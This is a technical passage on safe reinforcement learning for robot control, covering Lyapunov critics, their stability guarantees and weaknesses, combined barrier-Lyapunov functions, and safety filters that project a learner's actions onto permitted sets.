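The decrease condition needs a function L, just as the barrier condition needs h. A designer can compute L from a simplified model, or a program can learn it alongside the actor. A computed L comes with a proof but usually covers only a small region around the goal, while a learned L can cover a much larger region but has a weaker proof.

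### A quadratic from a linear model

Near the goal, most smooth systems behave almost like linear ones, and for a linear system a designer can compute L directly. Measure the state x from the goal, approximate the dynamics by dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and choose positive definite matrices M and R that weight distance and effort. If some controller can stabilise the linear model, the Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + M = 0

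has a positive definite solution P. The function L = xᵀPx is then the total future cost, the integral of xᵀMx + uᵀRu, under the best controller, u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx. Engineers call this controller the linear quadratic regulator. Under it, L falls at the rate xᵀMx + uᵀRu, which is positive everywhere except at the goal.

Consider a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. Let θ be its angle from upright and ω its angular speed, in units where dω/dt = sin θ + u. The linear model replaces sin θ by θ. With M and R equal to the identity, the Riccati equation gives

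L = θ² + 2.41 (θ + ω)²

Suppose the motor supplies at most half the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so |u| ≤ 0.5. When the pendulum is at rest 40° from upright, gravity's torque exceeds the motor's, and L rises whatever the controller does. The largest level set of L inside which a permitted torque can always lower L reaches only about 22° from upright for a pendulum at rest. Yet the motor can bring the pendulum upright from any angle by rocking it back and forth until it has enough energy. Rocking raises L at times, so a learner restricted to actions that lower this L could never discover that strategy.

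Within its region, a designed L provides a guarantee that does not depend on how much the critic has learned. In *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints*, Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif (2026) impose a known Lyapunov function as a constraint while an actor-critic program adapts its critic. A poor critic then reduces performance but does not affect stability. In their simulations, the learned controller performed significantly better than a nominal stabilising controller over a range of starting states. They justify the approach on the grounds that stability analyses of such programs always assume a stabilisable system. That makes it reasonable to assume that a Lyapunov function exists, but someone still has to find a formula for it.

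A designed L may also fail to fit a learned controller. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) tested the regulator's quadratic on a neural network that balanced a simulated pendulum. The quadratic rose in too many states to certify the network, but a function learned together with the network did certify it.

### The discounted distance as L

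Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, introduced the Lyapunov critic. Its cost c is the expected distance from the goal after the next step, and L is the expected discounted sum of these costs under the current actor. A network learns L(x, u) by temporal differences, like an ordinary critic, with the target

c + γ L̄(x′, u′)

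where L̄ is again the slowly moving copy. (The original formula takes the largest L̄ over all next actions, while later methods use the actor's own next action.) The network outputs a vector, and L is the squared length of that vector, so it is never negative.

A value function of this kind does not automatically satisfy the decrease condition. For a deterministic system and an exact L, write L′ for the value at the next state. Then L = c + γL′, so

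L′ = (L − c) / γ

It follows that L falls only if c > (1 − γ)L, and falls at the rate β only if c ≥ (1 − γ(1 − β))L. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, c must exceed 1% of L for L to fall at all, and must be at least 10.9% of L for it to fall at the required rate. For example, if L = 50 and c = 1, then L′ = 49/0.99 ≈ 49.5. L has fallen, but the decrease condition requires L′ ≤ 45, which needs a cost of at least 5.45.

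The shortfall here comes from a slow policy. If the distance shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, then L = c/(1 − γρ), and L shrinks by the same factor. With L = 50 and c = 1, ρ ≈ 0.99, so the vehicle covers about 1% of the remaining distance per step, while β = 0.1 requires 10%.

L can even rise under a policy that eventually reaches the goal. In tracking tasks, Han and colleagues' cost covers only the parts of the state that should follow the reference. If that part is the position, a vehicle that speeds past its goal has almost no cost at that moment but must then travel a long way back. With L = 50 and c = 0.1, the next value of L is about 50.4. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) examines a popular type of continuous-time actor-critic controller whose stability analysis relies on the value function itself. It identifies a problem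 in the analysis and constructs a counterexample to the control scheme.

Han and colleagues also tried a sum of costs over the next N steps. On the cart-pole task, sums over 5 to 20 steps and the full discounted value gave similar final costs. But after a sudden push of 80 to 150 newtons, the controllers trained with longer horizons dropped the pole more often.

### Four meanings of "stable"

The proof behind the Lyapunov critic concerns a weaker property than the word "stable" suggests to a control engineer.

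| Property | Requirement | Behaviour it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | The system stays as close to the goal as desired if it starts close enough | Circling the goal for ever |
| Asymptotic stability | Lyapunov stability, and the system converges to the goal from nearby starts | Very slow convergence |
| Exponential stability | After k steps the distance is at most Cρᵏ times the initial distance, with ρ < 1 | Temporary growth, up to the factor C |
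| Stability in mean cost | The expected cost tends to zero from every start whose cost is at most b | Long excursions on the way, and slow convergence |

The decrease condition gives exponential stability if L lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance to the goal. Han and colleagues defined stability in mean cost, which requires only convergence. Zhao and colleagues adopt this definition for their barrier-Lyapunov method but warn that it does not imply Lyapunov stability. They cite Vinograd's counterexample, a nonlinear system in which every trajectory converges to the goal, but some that start very close to it first travel far away.

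An average can also hide rare events. Suppose that at step k the system is √k metres from the goal with probability 1/k and at the goal otherwise. Its mean distance is 1/√k, which tends to zero, even though the system lands farther away each time it misses the goal.

### The theorem behind the Lyapunov critic

Let μ be the long-run distribution of states, obtained by averaging over all time steps of an endless run. The theorem of Han and colleagues establishes stability in mean cost if there are positive constants a₁, a₂ and κ such that

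a₁ c(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ a₂ c(x) in every state, and

E_μ[L(x′) − L(x)] ≤ −κ E_μ[c(x)]

An ordinary Lyapunov proof requires checking that the function decreases in infinitely many states. Here a single inequality between averages replaces those checks, and a program can estimate the averages from samples.

The proof assumes that the controlled system is ergodic, meaning that the distribution of states settles down to a unique limit. That limit is then μ. Averaged over N steps, the changes in L cancel except at the two ends:

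(1/N) Σ E[L(xₖ₊₁) − L(xₖ)] = (E[L(x_N)] − E[L(x₀)]) / N

If L is bounded, the right-hand side tends to zero as N grows. The left-hand side of the theorem's inequality is therefore zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ −κ E_μ[c]. Since costs are never negative, the long-run average cost must be zero. Han and colleagues also assume that training can start from any state whose cost is at most b, which lets them extend the result from the average over starting states to each starting state.

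The argument is valid, but L contributes almost nothing to it. The changes in any bounded function cancel in the same way under any policy, so the inequality holds exactly when the long-run average cost is zero. Verifying the inequality is therefore as hard as verifying the conclusion. An ordinary Lyapunov function is useful because a condition on single steps implies something about long-run behavior, and the averaged condition lacks that advantage.

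The bound L ≤ a₂c is also not guaranteed near the goal, where c can get arbitrarily close to zero. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023), which builds on the same theorem, argues that a large enough a₂ always satisfies the bound because L can never exceed c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the largest possible cost. This argument works only if c stays above some positive number. The bound does hold for a policy that already converges exponentially, but exponential convergence is a stronger property than the theorem is meant to prove.

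As with the learned barrier, the theorem cannot apply to an actor that keeps exploring. Han and colleagues require a minimum average randomness in the actions during training, which keeps the long-run average cost positive. The theorem can therefore apply only to a controller whose randomness vanishes at the goal.

### From the long run to a replay buffer

During training, the program replaces the average over μ by an average over a batch from the replay buffer:

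average of [ L(x′, u′) − L(x, u) + κc ] ≤ 0

Here u is the recorded action and u′ is a new sample from the current actor. The actor's loss weights this average by a multiplier that grows while the average is positive. The loss contains no reward, so the actor is trained only to satisfy this inequality and maintain the required randomness.

A policy that never reaches the goal can satisfy the inequality. Suppose a vehicle's cost after k steps is 0.1 + 4.36 × 0.9ᵏ, so it ends up stuck 0.1 m from the goal. With γ = 0.99, L starts at 50 and settles at 10. Over an episode of 200 steps, L falls by an average of 0.20 per step, and the average cost is 0.32. With κ = 0.5, the inequality requires an average fall of 0.16, so the policy satisfies it. Over 1,000 steps, L falls by an average of only 0.04 per step against a required 0.07, so the same policy fails. The result depends on episode length because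 data from short episodes come mostly from the approach to the goal, while the theorem concerns the vehicle's behaviour after that.

The buffer also mixes states from many earlier actors, so its average does not describe the current actor. Because the inequality concerns an average, a large decrease in the Lyapunov function at common states can offset an increase at rare ones.

*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* includes a bound on the error that comes from using episodes of finite length T:

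2 (k + 1) c_max T^(q−1) / (1 − γ)

In this formula, k is a rate and q is an unknown constant, both between 0 and 1. With k = 1, c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.5, the bound is 28 for 200 steps. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take episodes of 16 million steps, and the vehicle in the example passed by a margin of only 0.04.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) develops a finite-sample version with a probabilistic guarantee. It also shows that the policy-gradient method REINFORCE is a special case of its update rule, with the cost as the Lyapunov function. Minimising the cost alone therefore already pushes a policy towards stability, but it provides no condition for deciding whether the policy is stable.

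The case for the Lyapunov critic therefore rests mainly on experiments. Han and colleagues trained ten controllers per task in simulation. On cart-pole, a running robot, a robot arm and a swimming robot, the final costs were about the same as with soft actor-critic. The largest difference was in a gene network, where the controller had to make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal. Soft actor-critic sometimes failed to learn this task, while the Lyapunov version learned it in every run and settled on the reference from all 20 random starting states. Even after the researchers excluded the failed soft actor-critic runs, the Lyapunov controllers performed better when pole lengths and gene parameters were altered. These results are good evidence, independent of the theorem, that the loss trains robust controllers.

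### Adapting the rate

Han and colleagues leave the choice of κ to the designer. The 2023 method adjusts the required rate during training instead. For a single transition its condition is

L′ − L ≤ −k (L − λL′), or equivalently L′ ≤ L (1 − k)/(1 − kλ)

The program keeps the multiplier m, which weights the constraint in the actor's loss, between 0 and 1. It sets k = 1 − m and λ = m, with λ capped at γ. While the actor violates the condition, m is high, and when m = 0.9, L must fall by only about 1% per step. As the violations disappear, m drops, and when m = 0.5, L must fall by 33% per step.

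This adaptive method had the lowest average cost on seven of ten simulated tasks, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from adapting κ. The comparison included Han and colleagues' method with a small fixed κ and with a larger one. For the running robot, the larger κ alone cut the average cost from 119.5 to 1.8, and the adaptive method reached 1.7. For a point that had to follow a circle, the corresponding costs were 958.6, 112.0 and 111.1. Adaptation made a clearer difference for a two-armed space robot, with a cost of 26.1 against 63.6 for the larger fixed κ. Tuning κ first would therefore make comparisons of Lyapunov critics more informative.

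### Training on the Lyapunov conditions themselves

Chang and Gao do not tie L to a cost at all. Their network starts from random weights and learns to reduce

average of [ max(0, −L(x)) + max(0, (L(x′) − L(x))/Δt) ] + L(goal)²

The three terms penalise negative values, increases over time and a non-zero value at the goal. The actor receives a penalty whenever its actions make L rise. L does not depend on the reward, so the two can serve different purposes. In simulations of a walking robot and a hopping robot, the reward was for speed, while L concerned only upright posture. Han and colleagues' critic could not be used there because it needs a cost that measures distance from a goal state. A function equal to zero everywhere also reduces the loss to zero, so a low loss does not by itself show that L is useful.

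Chang and Gao call their functions "almost Lyapunov" because they rely on a theorem that allows L to increase in small, isolated regions. If these regions are small enough, the system stays inside a level set of L and converges to a neighbourhood of the goal, though not necessarily to the goal itself.

Chang and Gao's method learned to fly a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables along a horizontal path, a task on which Han and colleagues' method produced no working controller. In the 2023 paper on adaptive rates, however, Chang and Gao's method did worse on cart-pole, with an average cost of 104.8 against 31.0 for the version of Han and colleagues' method with the small κ. Limited data may explain part of this difference. Chang and Gao's L describes only the current actor, so every update needs fresh trajectories, and the cart-pole runs stopped at 300,000 steps.

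Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of L trainable on old data by letting it depend on the action too. For a recorded transition from x to x′ under action u, they ask for

L(x′, π(x′)) ≤ L(x, u) − μΔt

where π(x′) is the action that the current actor would take at x′. A bad action from an earlier actor does no harm, since L(x, u) can simply be high for that action. The margin μ > 0 also excludes the function that is zero everywhere.

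Under this condition, L is at least μ times the time the actor still needs to reach the goal. An actor that halves its distance to the goal every second never reaches it, so no finite L can satisfy the condition along its whole path. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that the loss cannot reach zero at the goal. They train with the margin and drop it when they test for stability.

On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, soft actor-critic with this L reached the highest reward in the fewest steps, averaged over ten runs. It was compared with plain soft actor-critic, Han and colleagues' method, Chang and Gao's method and proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that learns only from fresh data. For a quadrotor, Gill and Constantiescu added their L to proximal policy optimisation, because soft actor-critic had failed on such tasks before. This combination learned faster than Chang and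 Gao's method and reached a similar reward. But because it used only fresh data, the experiment could not test whether reusing old data helps on a harder system. Gill and Constantiescu list as limitations that they have no stability theory, did not examine the bias from old data and ran no hardware tests.

In *MSACL*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) address the bias by giving less weight to recorded sequences that the current actor would be unlikely to repeat. If each of ten actions is 0.8 times as likely as when it was recorded, the sequence gets a weight of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. They train L on several steps at a time and check whether the distance shrinks as fast as exponential stability requires. The method outperformed earlier Lyapunov methods on six simulated benchmarks, though they say that a neural L lacks the formal guarantees of an analytical one.

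If L keeps learning while the controller runs, it can rise even as the system approaches the goal, simply because the network's weights w have changed:

dL/dt = ∇ₓL · dx/dt + ∇_wL · dw/dt

*Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) includes the second term in its constraint and limits the critic's learning accordingly.

### One function for safety and progress

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Du, Han and colleagues (2023) train a single critic V to serve as both L and h. V is zero at the goal, below a threshold in every safe state, and at or above the threshold in every state that is unsafe or irrecoverable. A system that starts below the threshold and keeps lowering V reaches the goal and never enters an unsafe state.

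The function (9.5 − p)² from the track example, with the goal at 9.5 m and the wall at 10 m, does not have this shape. It equals only 0.25 at the wall, so the threshold can be at most 0.25, which covers only starting positions beyond 9 m. To cover every starting position from 0 m, V must be at least 9.5² = 90.25 at the wall. A designer could do this by multiplying the function by 361 beyond the goal.

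Du and colleagues obtain the shape from the costs. The cost of a safe state is its distance from the goal, and the cost of an unsafe state is a large constant, 2,000 in their experiments. With γ = 0.999 and episodes of 200 steps, V is at most about 760 at states from which the robot reaches the goal in time. If the large cost repeats forever, as their lemma assumes, V exceeds 1.6 million at states from which the robot crashes, so their threshold of 2,000 lies between the two values. As with the learned barrier of Zhao and colleagues, a continuous network has to approximate this jump with a slope. Du and colleagues found that the trained critic classified some unsafe states near the corner of an obstacle as safe.

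Their theorem applies the averaging argument to the states that are neither at the goal nor unsafe. It shows that the robot leaves this region in finite time, either by reaching the goal or by crashing, and that the initial value of V determines which. An important difference from Han and colleagues' training is that the penalty for a V that fails to decrease is part of the critic's loss, not the actor's. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by changing V without changing how the robot flies.

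They tested the method on a quadrotor that had to reach a target in a vertical plane with obstacles. Over five training runs, it caused fewer violations than three other safe learning methods. In simulation, the critic's safety ratings correctly separated starts that led to the goal from those that led to violations. They then transferred the controllers to a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, tracked by motion capture. They report that it reached the target and avoided obstacles better with their method than with the others, but they show individual flight paths and give no failure rates.

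Du and colleagues chose a single function because separate ones can conflict. When they used separate functions in a quadratic program, the quadrotor often got stuck in front of a wall between it and the target. But such a program optimizes only one step ahead, and if its L measures the straight-line distance to the target, any detour makes L rise. An L learned from flights around the wall would fall along the detour, even with a separate barrier function. Du and colleagues also tried to train two separate critics, which is more relevant to their choice, but they report only that the training failed to converge.

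A combined function removes the conflict because one decrease condition covers both aims, but it makes safety depend on progress. If gusts of wind push V up for several steps, the proof no longer rules out a crash. A controller with two functions can give up progress for a while and still enforce the barrier condition, as in the program of Ames and colleagues. Two functions also let the designer set η and β separately, and Zhao and colleagues keep them apart in their actor-critic methods. For a quadrotor that always flies to the same target among the same obstacles, one function may well be enough. If the target changes with every flight, V must be relearned each time, while h can stay the same.

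## Correcting the actor's actions with a safety filter

A barrier function determines which actions are permitted. When the actor proposes a forbidden action, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one before it reaches the system. This takes little computation, but it makes training harder because the actor then learns from the results of actions it did not propose.

### The smallest correction

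For control-affine dynamics the barrier condition is linear in the action:

a·u ≥ b, with a = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = −c h(x) − ∇h(x)·f(x)

Given a proposed action u₀, the filter solves the quadratic program

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to a·u ≥ b

If u₀ meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary a·u = b, and the shortest way there runs along a. Substituting u = u₀ + λa into a·u = b gives λ, and so

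u = u₀ + a (b − a·u₀) / ‖a‖²

Suppose a robot is at (2, 0), in metres, next to an obstacle of radius 1 m centred at the origin, and the controller sets the robot's velocity directly. Let h be the distance to the obstacle's surface, so h = 1 and its gradient (1, 0) points away from the obstacle. With c = 0.5 per second (many papers write α for this rate), the robot may approach the obstacle at no more than ch = 0.5 m/s. The actor proposes the velocity (−1, 0.4), which approaches the obstacle 0.5 m/s too fast. The filter adds 0.5 × (1, 0), and the robot moves at (−0.5, 0.4). The filter leaves the sideways speed unchanged because it does not affect the approach speed at this position. After 0.1 s the robot is at (1.95, 0.04), where h ≈ 0.950.

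The length of the correction in the formula is the shortfall divided by ‖a‖, so when the action barely affects h, the correction must be large and may exceed the actuators' limits. If a is zero, as it is for a relative degree above one, no correction helps. Actuator limits and further obstacles add constraints to the program, which then generally needs a numerical solver.

### Adding up past corrections

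An early filter for reinforcement learning came from Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*. Their nominal model may be poor, so they estimate the unknown remainder d of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns both an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). For a barrier function of the form h = p·x + q, the filter requires

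p·(f(x) + g(x)u + μ(x)) − k |p|·σ(x) + q ≥ (1 − η) h(x) − ε

Here |p| is the entrywise absolute value of p. The term with k subtracts the worst error within k standard deviations, which makes the filter stricter where data are scarce. The slack ε lets the program return an action even if the actuators are too weak to meet the constraint, and each unit of slack adds a penalty of about 10¹².

If ε is zero in every safe state and the error estimates hold, the safe set is forward invariant. If the shortfall is at most ε, adding ε/η to both sides of the condition shows that h never falls below −ε/η. With η = 0.1, for example, a shortfall of 1 cm per step can let a vehicle intrude by up to 10 cm. The theorem gives these results "with probability (1 − δ)". The suggested k = 2 corresponds to 95%, but only for the error at a single state. A guarantee for a whole run needs error bounds that hold at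 every state visited, which takes a larger k.

Cheng and colleagues also identified the learning problem. If the algorithm updates its policy around the proposals, it searches near actions that the robot never took. In the example, it would look for improvements around an approach speed of 1 m/s, although the filter reduces every such proposal to 0.5 m/s. They therefore add the corrections from all earlier rounds to the actor's output and filter the sum. The correction of +0.5 moves the next proposal from −1 to −0.5, so exploration covers permitted speeds as well as forbidden ones.

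Adding the corrections exactly would require storing every earlier actor and solving a quadratic program for each. The method instead trains a second network to predict the accumulated correction from the state. Errors in this network do not endanger the robot, because the filter still acts last, but they invalidate a second result in the paper, a bound on how much the expected reward can drop from one policy to the next.

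The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, with a nominal model that overestimated its mass and length by 40%. The filter was combined with two learning algorithms, trust region policy optimisation and deep deterministic policy gradients. Both kept the pendulum within the limit throughout training, while the same algorithms without the filter violated it severely. Under the first policy, the pendulum rested at the edge of the safe region because the filter made only the smallest correction needed to keep it safe. By the end of training, the filter no longer intervened. In this simulator, torque changes the angle within the same time step, so the angle limit has a relative degree of one. A physical pendulum would need Xiao and Belta's chain of functions.

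In the second test, the program controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 m from its neighbours. The filtered learners never broke this limit, whereas almost all trials without a filter included collisions. Deep deterministic policy gradients failed to learn a good policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version was still safe, which is evidence that the filter protects the cars even when learning fails. The filter needs a valid h, which Cheng and colleagues assume is given.

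### Part of the environment or part of the policy

Later work treats the filter either as part of the environment, so that the actor controls a system that alters some actions, or as part of the policy, so that the actor and filter together choose the executed action. This choice determines what the program stores and where it evaluates the critic. Below, Φ(x, u) denotes the action that the filter returns.

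| The filter belongs to | Action in the replay buffer | Next action in the critic's target | Critic's value in the actor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Proposed, u | Proposed, u′ | Q(x, u) |
| The policy | Executed, Φ(x, u) | Filtered, Φ(x′, u′) | Q(x, Φ(x, u)) |

Mixing the rows causes errors. If the buffer holds executed actions but the target uses an unfiltered u′, the critic has to evaluate actions it has no data on, such as driving at an obstacle at full speed. Its guess then enters the target and spreads to other states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Via Projection On A Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) reports that projecting actions generally disrupts Q-learning, which chooses actions directly from the critic, although a simple alternative solves the problem. For policy gradients, simple corrections are enough to remove the bias.

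The correction matters for algorithms that adjust the probability of sampled actions. Suppose the actor draws the robot's forward velocity from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The filter raises every draw below −0.5 to exactly −0.5. This changes 84% of the draws, so the executed action no longer has an ordinary probability density. If the draw is −1.3 and the outcome is better than expected, the update should lower the mean towards the draw. Putting the executed −0.5 into the formula for the normal distribution would raise the mean instead. The unbiased estimate therefore combines the probability of the proposed action with the return of the executed one.

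Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) formally compare the environment view and the policy view in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They assume the permitted actions form a convex set, so only one permitted action is nearest to the actor's proposal. Their first theorem shows that the best achievable return is the same under both views. In both, the actor proposes an action, the filter corrects it and the system responds, and the views differ only in how they group these steps. Neither view excludes any safe behaviour, since a permitted action passes through the filter unchanged.

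Even the training is identical for some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic, which learns the value of states and not of actions. Its updates use the proposed action's probability, the reward and the values of the states visited, none of which depends on where the filter belongs. If the two versions start from the same weights, they have the same networks after every update.

### Different proposals, same result

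Algorithms whose critic rates actions behave differently in the two views because the filter maps many proposals to the same executed action, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the robot example, (−1, 0.4), (−2, 0.4) and (−5, 0.4) all become (−0.5, 0.4), so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. A perfect critic in the environment view therefore gives them the same value. Since the value does not change in the direction of the correction, the critic does not push the actor towards the permitted actions.

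In the policy view the critic sees only executed actions, but the actor's gradient has to pass back through the filter. Emam and colleagues (2022) built this into soft actor-critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Their method, SAC-RCBF, requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst disturbance in an estimated range, much as Cheng and colleagues did. It replaces their learned compensation with a differentiable filter, so the actor minimises

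α log π(u | x) − Q(x, Φ(x, u))

where α is again the temperature. The program can now calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For one active constraint with fixed a and b, differentiating the closed form gives the matrix

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

where I is the identity. This matrix removes the part of any gradient that points along a. Suppose the critic's gradient at (−0.5, 0.4) is (3, 1), so that slowing the approach would help more than moving sideways faster. The actor receives only (0, 1). It learns to adjust the sideways speed and learns nothing about its approach speed. If two independent constraints are active at once, a robot with two action dimensions receives no gradient from the critic at all.

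With perfect critics, the two views give the same gradient, because Q(x, u) in the first equals Q(x, Φ(x, u)) in the second. They differ in practice because critics are imperfect. In the first view, a network trained on proposals on both sides of the boundary tends to smooth the corner where its values become flat, which leaves some slope on the forbidden side. This error can help the actor, whereas in the policy view the matrix removes the gradient in that direction however the critic is trained.

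Markgraf and colleagues illustrated the effect on a quadrotor balancing task by updating the action 50 times in a single state. In both views, the action did not reach the best permitted one. Their theory does not cover soft actor-critic or proximal policy optimisation, but a critic that rates proposed actions is flat under any algorithm. Randomness should help somewhat in soft actor-critic, because some sampled actions are permitted and receive a full gradient.

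### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy for action aliasing is to penalise the actor when the filter changes its proposed action. In the environment view, the program subtracts w‖u − Φ(x, u)‖² from the reward. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for the proposal (−1, 0.4) and 2.25 for (−2, 0.4), so the critic's value is no longer flat between them.

For a deterministic actor that can represent any policy, the penalty on corrections leaves the best executed behaviour unchanged, because the actor can propose the best permitted action itself and incur no penalty. But if the actor keeps exploring and the best action lies on the boundary of the permitted set, random variation regularly carries its proposals across the boundary, and the penalty pushes the average proposal away from the best action.

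In the policy view, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the gradient that the filter removes, so researchers instead add the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. Markgraf and colleagues note that this term accounts for only the current step and can push a proposed action to the boundary but no further. They propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties from the proposed action.

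Part of the penalty critic's advantage must come from approximation. Two proposals that the filter maps to the same action lead to the same future, so their exact penalty values differ only by the penalty at the current step. An exact penalty critic would therefore give the actor no stronger a gradient along the direction of the correction than the simple distance term does. In the paper's illustration, the trained network moved proposals into the interior of the permitted set, probably because it also smooths the corner at the boundary.

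They compared these options on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot that had to find its way around obstacles and a building's energy system. The filters used precomputed invariant sets or collision limits, not barrier functions, but the same theory covers any projection onto a convex set. Each method had seven training runs, and the results were as follows:

- Without penalties, the environment view did clearly better on three tasks with twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradients, an algorithm with a deterministic actor. Several runs in the policy view failed to converge. On the pendulum the two were close.
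- With penalties, the better of the two remedies for the policy view matched or beat the environment view on every task, at several times the computing time. The penalty critic did best on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system, and the distance term did best among obstacles.
- With advantage actor-critic, penalties greatly improved the pendulum and quadrotor results and slightly worsened the obstacle task.

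The comparison with penalties somewhat favours the policy view, because the environment view had only one remedy and the researchers reported the best of four penalty weights for each. The setback among obstacles is consistent with the argument about exploring actors, since the shortest safe path there runs along the boundary. For a first attempt, the environment view with a modest penalty is the simpler choice because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Its failures without a penalty were also milder.

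### Hiding the correction from the learner

Tracking tasks allow another way to handle the filter's corrections. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, train a network to compensate for errors in an aircraft model while a conventional controller flies the aircraft. The reward depends on the difference between the aircraft's tracking error e and the error x_m that a reference model predicts. If the filter changes the command, the aircraft no longer follows the prediction, and the network would compensate for the filter's correction as if it were a modelling error.

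Their solution feeds the correction v into the reference model as well. In simplified form, with K the controller's gain, ν the network's output and Δ the modelling error,

de/dt = −K e + ν + Δ − v

dx_m/dt = −K x_m − v

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes v. The difference between e and x_m then depends on the filter only through Δ, which can vary with the command. The network can bring this difference to zero by setting ν = −Δ.

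In a simulated flight, some commands would have taken the aircraft past its 30° limits on roll and pitch. With the hedged reference model, the network did not counteract the filter's interventions. Without hedging, the network's parameters grew until they reached a preset bound. The evidence is one flight scenario, which demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it matters. The method also needs a reference model, which a robot learning to find its own way to a goal does not have.

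### Removing the filter after training

A filter has to run for as long as the robot does, and it needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position relative to every obstacle. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use the filter only during training and try to teach the actor to do without it. They treat the filter as part of the environment and add a reward term for each proposal:

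min(a·u₀ − b, 0) + exp(−‖u₀ − u‖²/s²) − 1

The first part is the amount by which the proposal u₀ violates the barrier condition. The second depends on the distance between the proposal and the filtered action u, with s setting the scale. Both are zero if the filter does not intervene. With s = 0.5, the proposal (−1, 0.4) scores −0.5 + 0.37 − 1 = −1.13. The term has a weight of 100 in the navigation task, so this one step would subtract 113 points, while moving towards the goal at full speed adds 20. This gives the actor a strong incentive to propose permitted actions itself.

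The task was to steer a robot in two dimensions from a random start to a random goal, past randomly placed obstacles. As in the worked example, the controller set the velocity directly. The researchers trained four versions with proximal policy optimisation in 4,096 parallel simulations and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
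|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the version trained with the filter alone did worse than the version trained without one. Action aliasing explains this well. During training, proposing to drive into an obstacle had the same consequences as proposing a cautious approach, so the actor had no reason to avoid dangerous proposals. The version trained with neither aid did experience collisions and their penalties.

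The reward term accounts for almost all of the safety that remains after the filter is removed. Without the filter, the version trained with both succeeded in 92.7% of runs and the version trained with the reward term alone in 91.9%, a difference of eight runs in 1,000 that chance could explain. The filter's contribution was clearer under random disturbances of about 20% of the maximum speed, when the rates were 91.7% and 87.6%. Differences of a few points remain uncertain because the researchers report one figure per version, with no spread over repeated training runs. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

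Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and tested it on hardware without a filter. The network set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times per second. For obstacle avoidance, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, which the robot located with a depth camera and approximated as a cylinder. The robot steered around the obstacles even when the operator's velocity command pointed straight at them.

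For stairs, h was the forward distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so a small h meant the foot was at risk of hitting the riser. The robot could not see the stairs and used only its internal sensors. It climbed 14 cm steps made from wooden pallets, and concrete steps outdoors. It also climbed 30 cm steps, on which a robot trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. The researchers don't report the number of trials or a success rate. They also changed the stair-climbing reward in two other ways, adapting the target foot height to the next step and penalising forces on the swinging foot, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the barrier function.

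Removing the filter also removes the guarantee, because the proof of forward invariance requires every executed action to meet the barrier condition. The filter ensures this, except for errors due to the model, the sensing and the time step. Without it, the robot executes whatever action the network outputs, and training has only made violations less common in the situations it covered. In the navigation test, unsuccessful runs rose from 10 to 73 in 1,000 when the filter was removed. The resulting 92.7% success rate applies to random environments like those in the test and gives no bound on how badly the actor may behave in an unfamiliar one.

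### A learned filter that looks ahead

Hand-designed barrier functions are better suited to avoiding obstacles than to preventing falls, since a legged robot may stumble for several steps before it hits the ground. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) learn the barrier function h for such cases and keep the filter after training. Their safety critic estimates whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. They label each recorded state by what happened in those steps and give less weight to later failures. Another loss term encourages the critic's output to satisfy a barrier condition along safe trajectories.

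Five such networks make separate predictions, and the method uses the average of the most pessimistic ones. One version of the critic rates state and action together, so the filter needs no model of the dynamics. The program approximates the critic as linear around the proposal, which turns the barrier condition into a·u ≥ b again. If the proposal fails it, the filter returns

u = u₀ + a (b − a·u₀) / (‖a‖² + s²/w)

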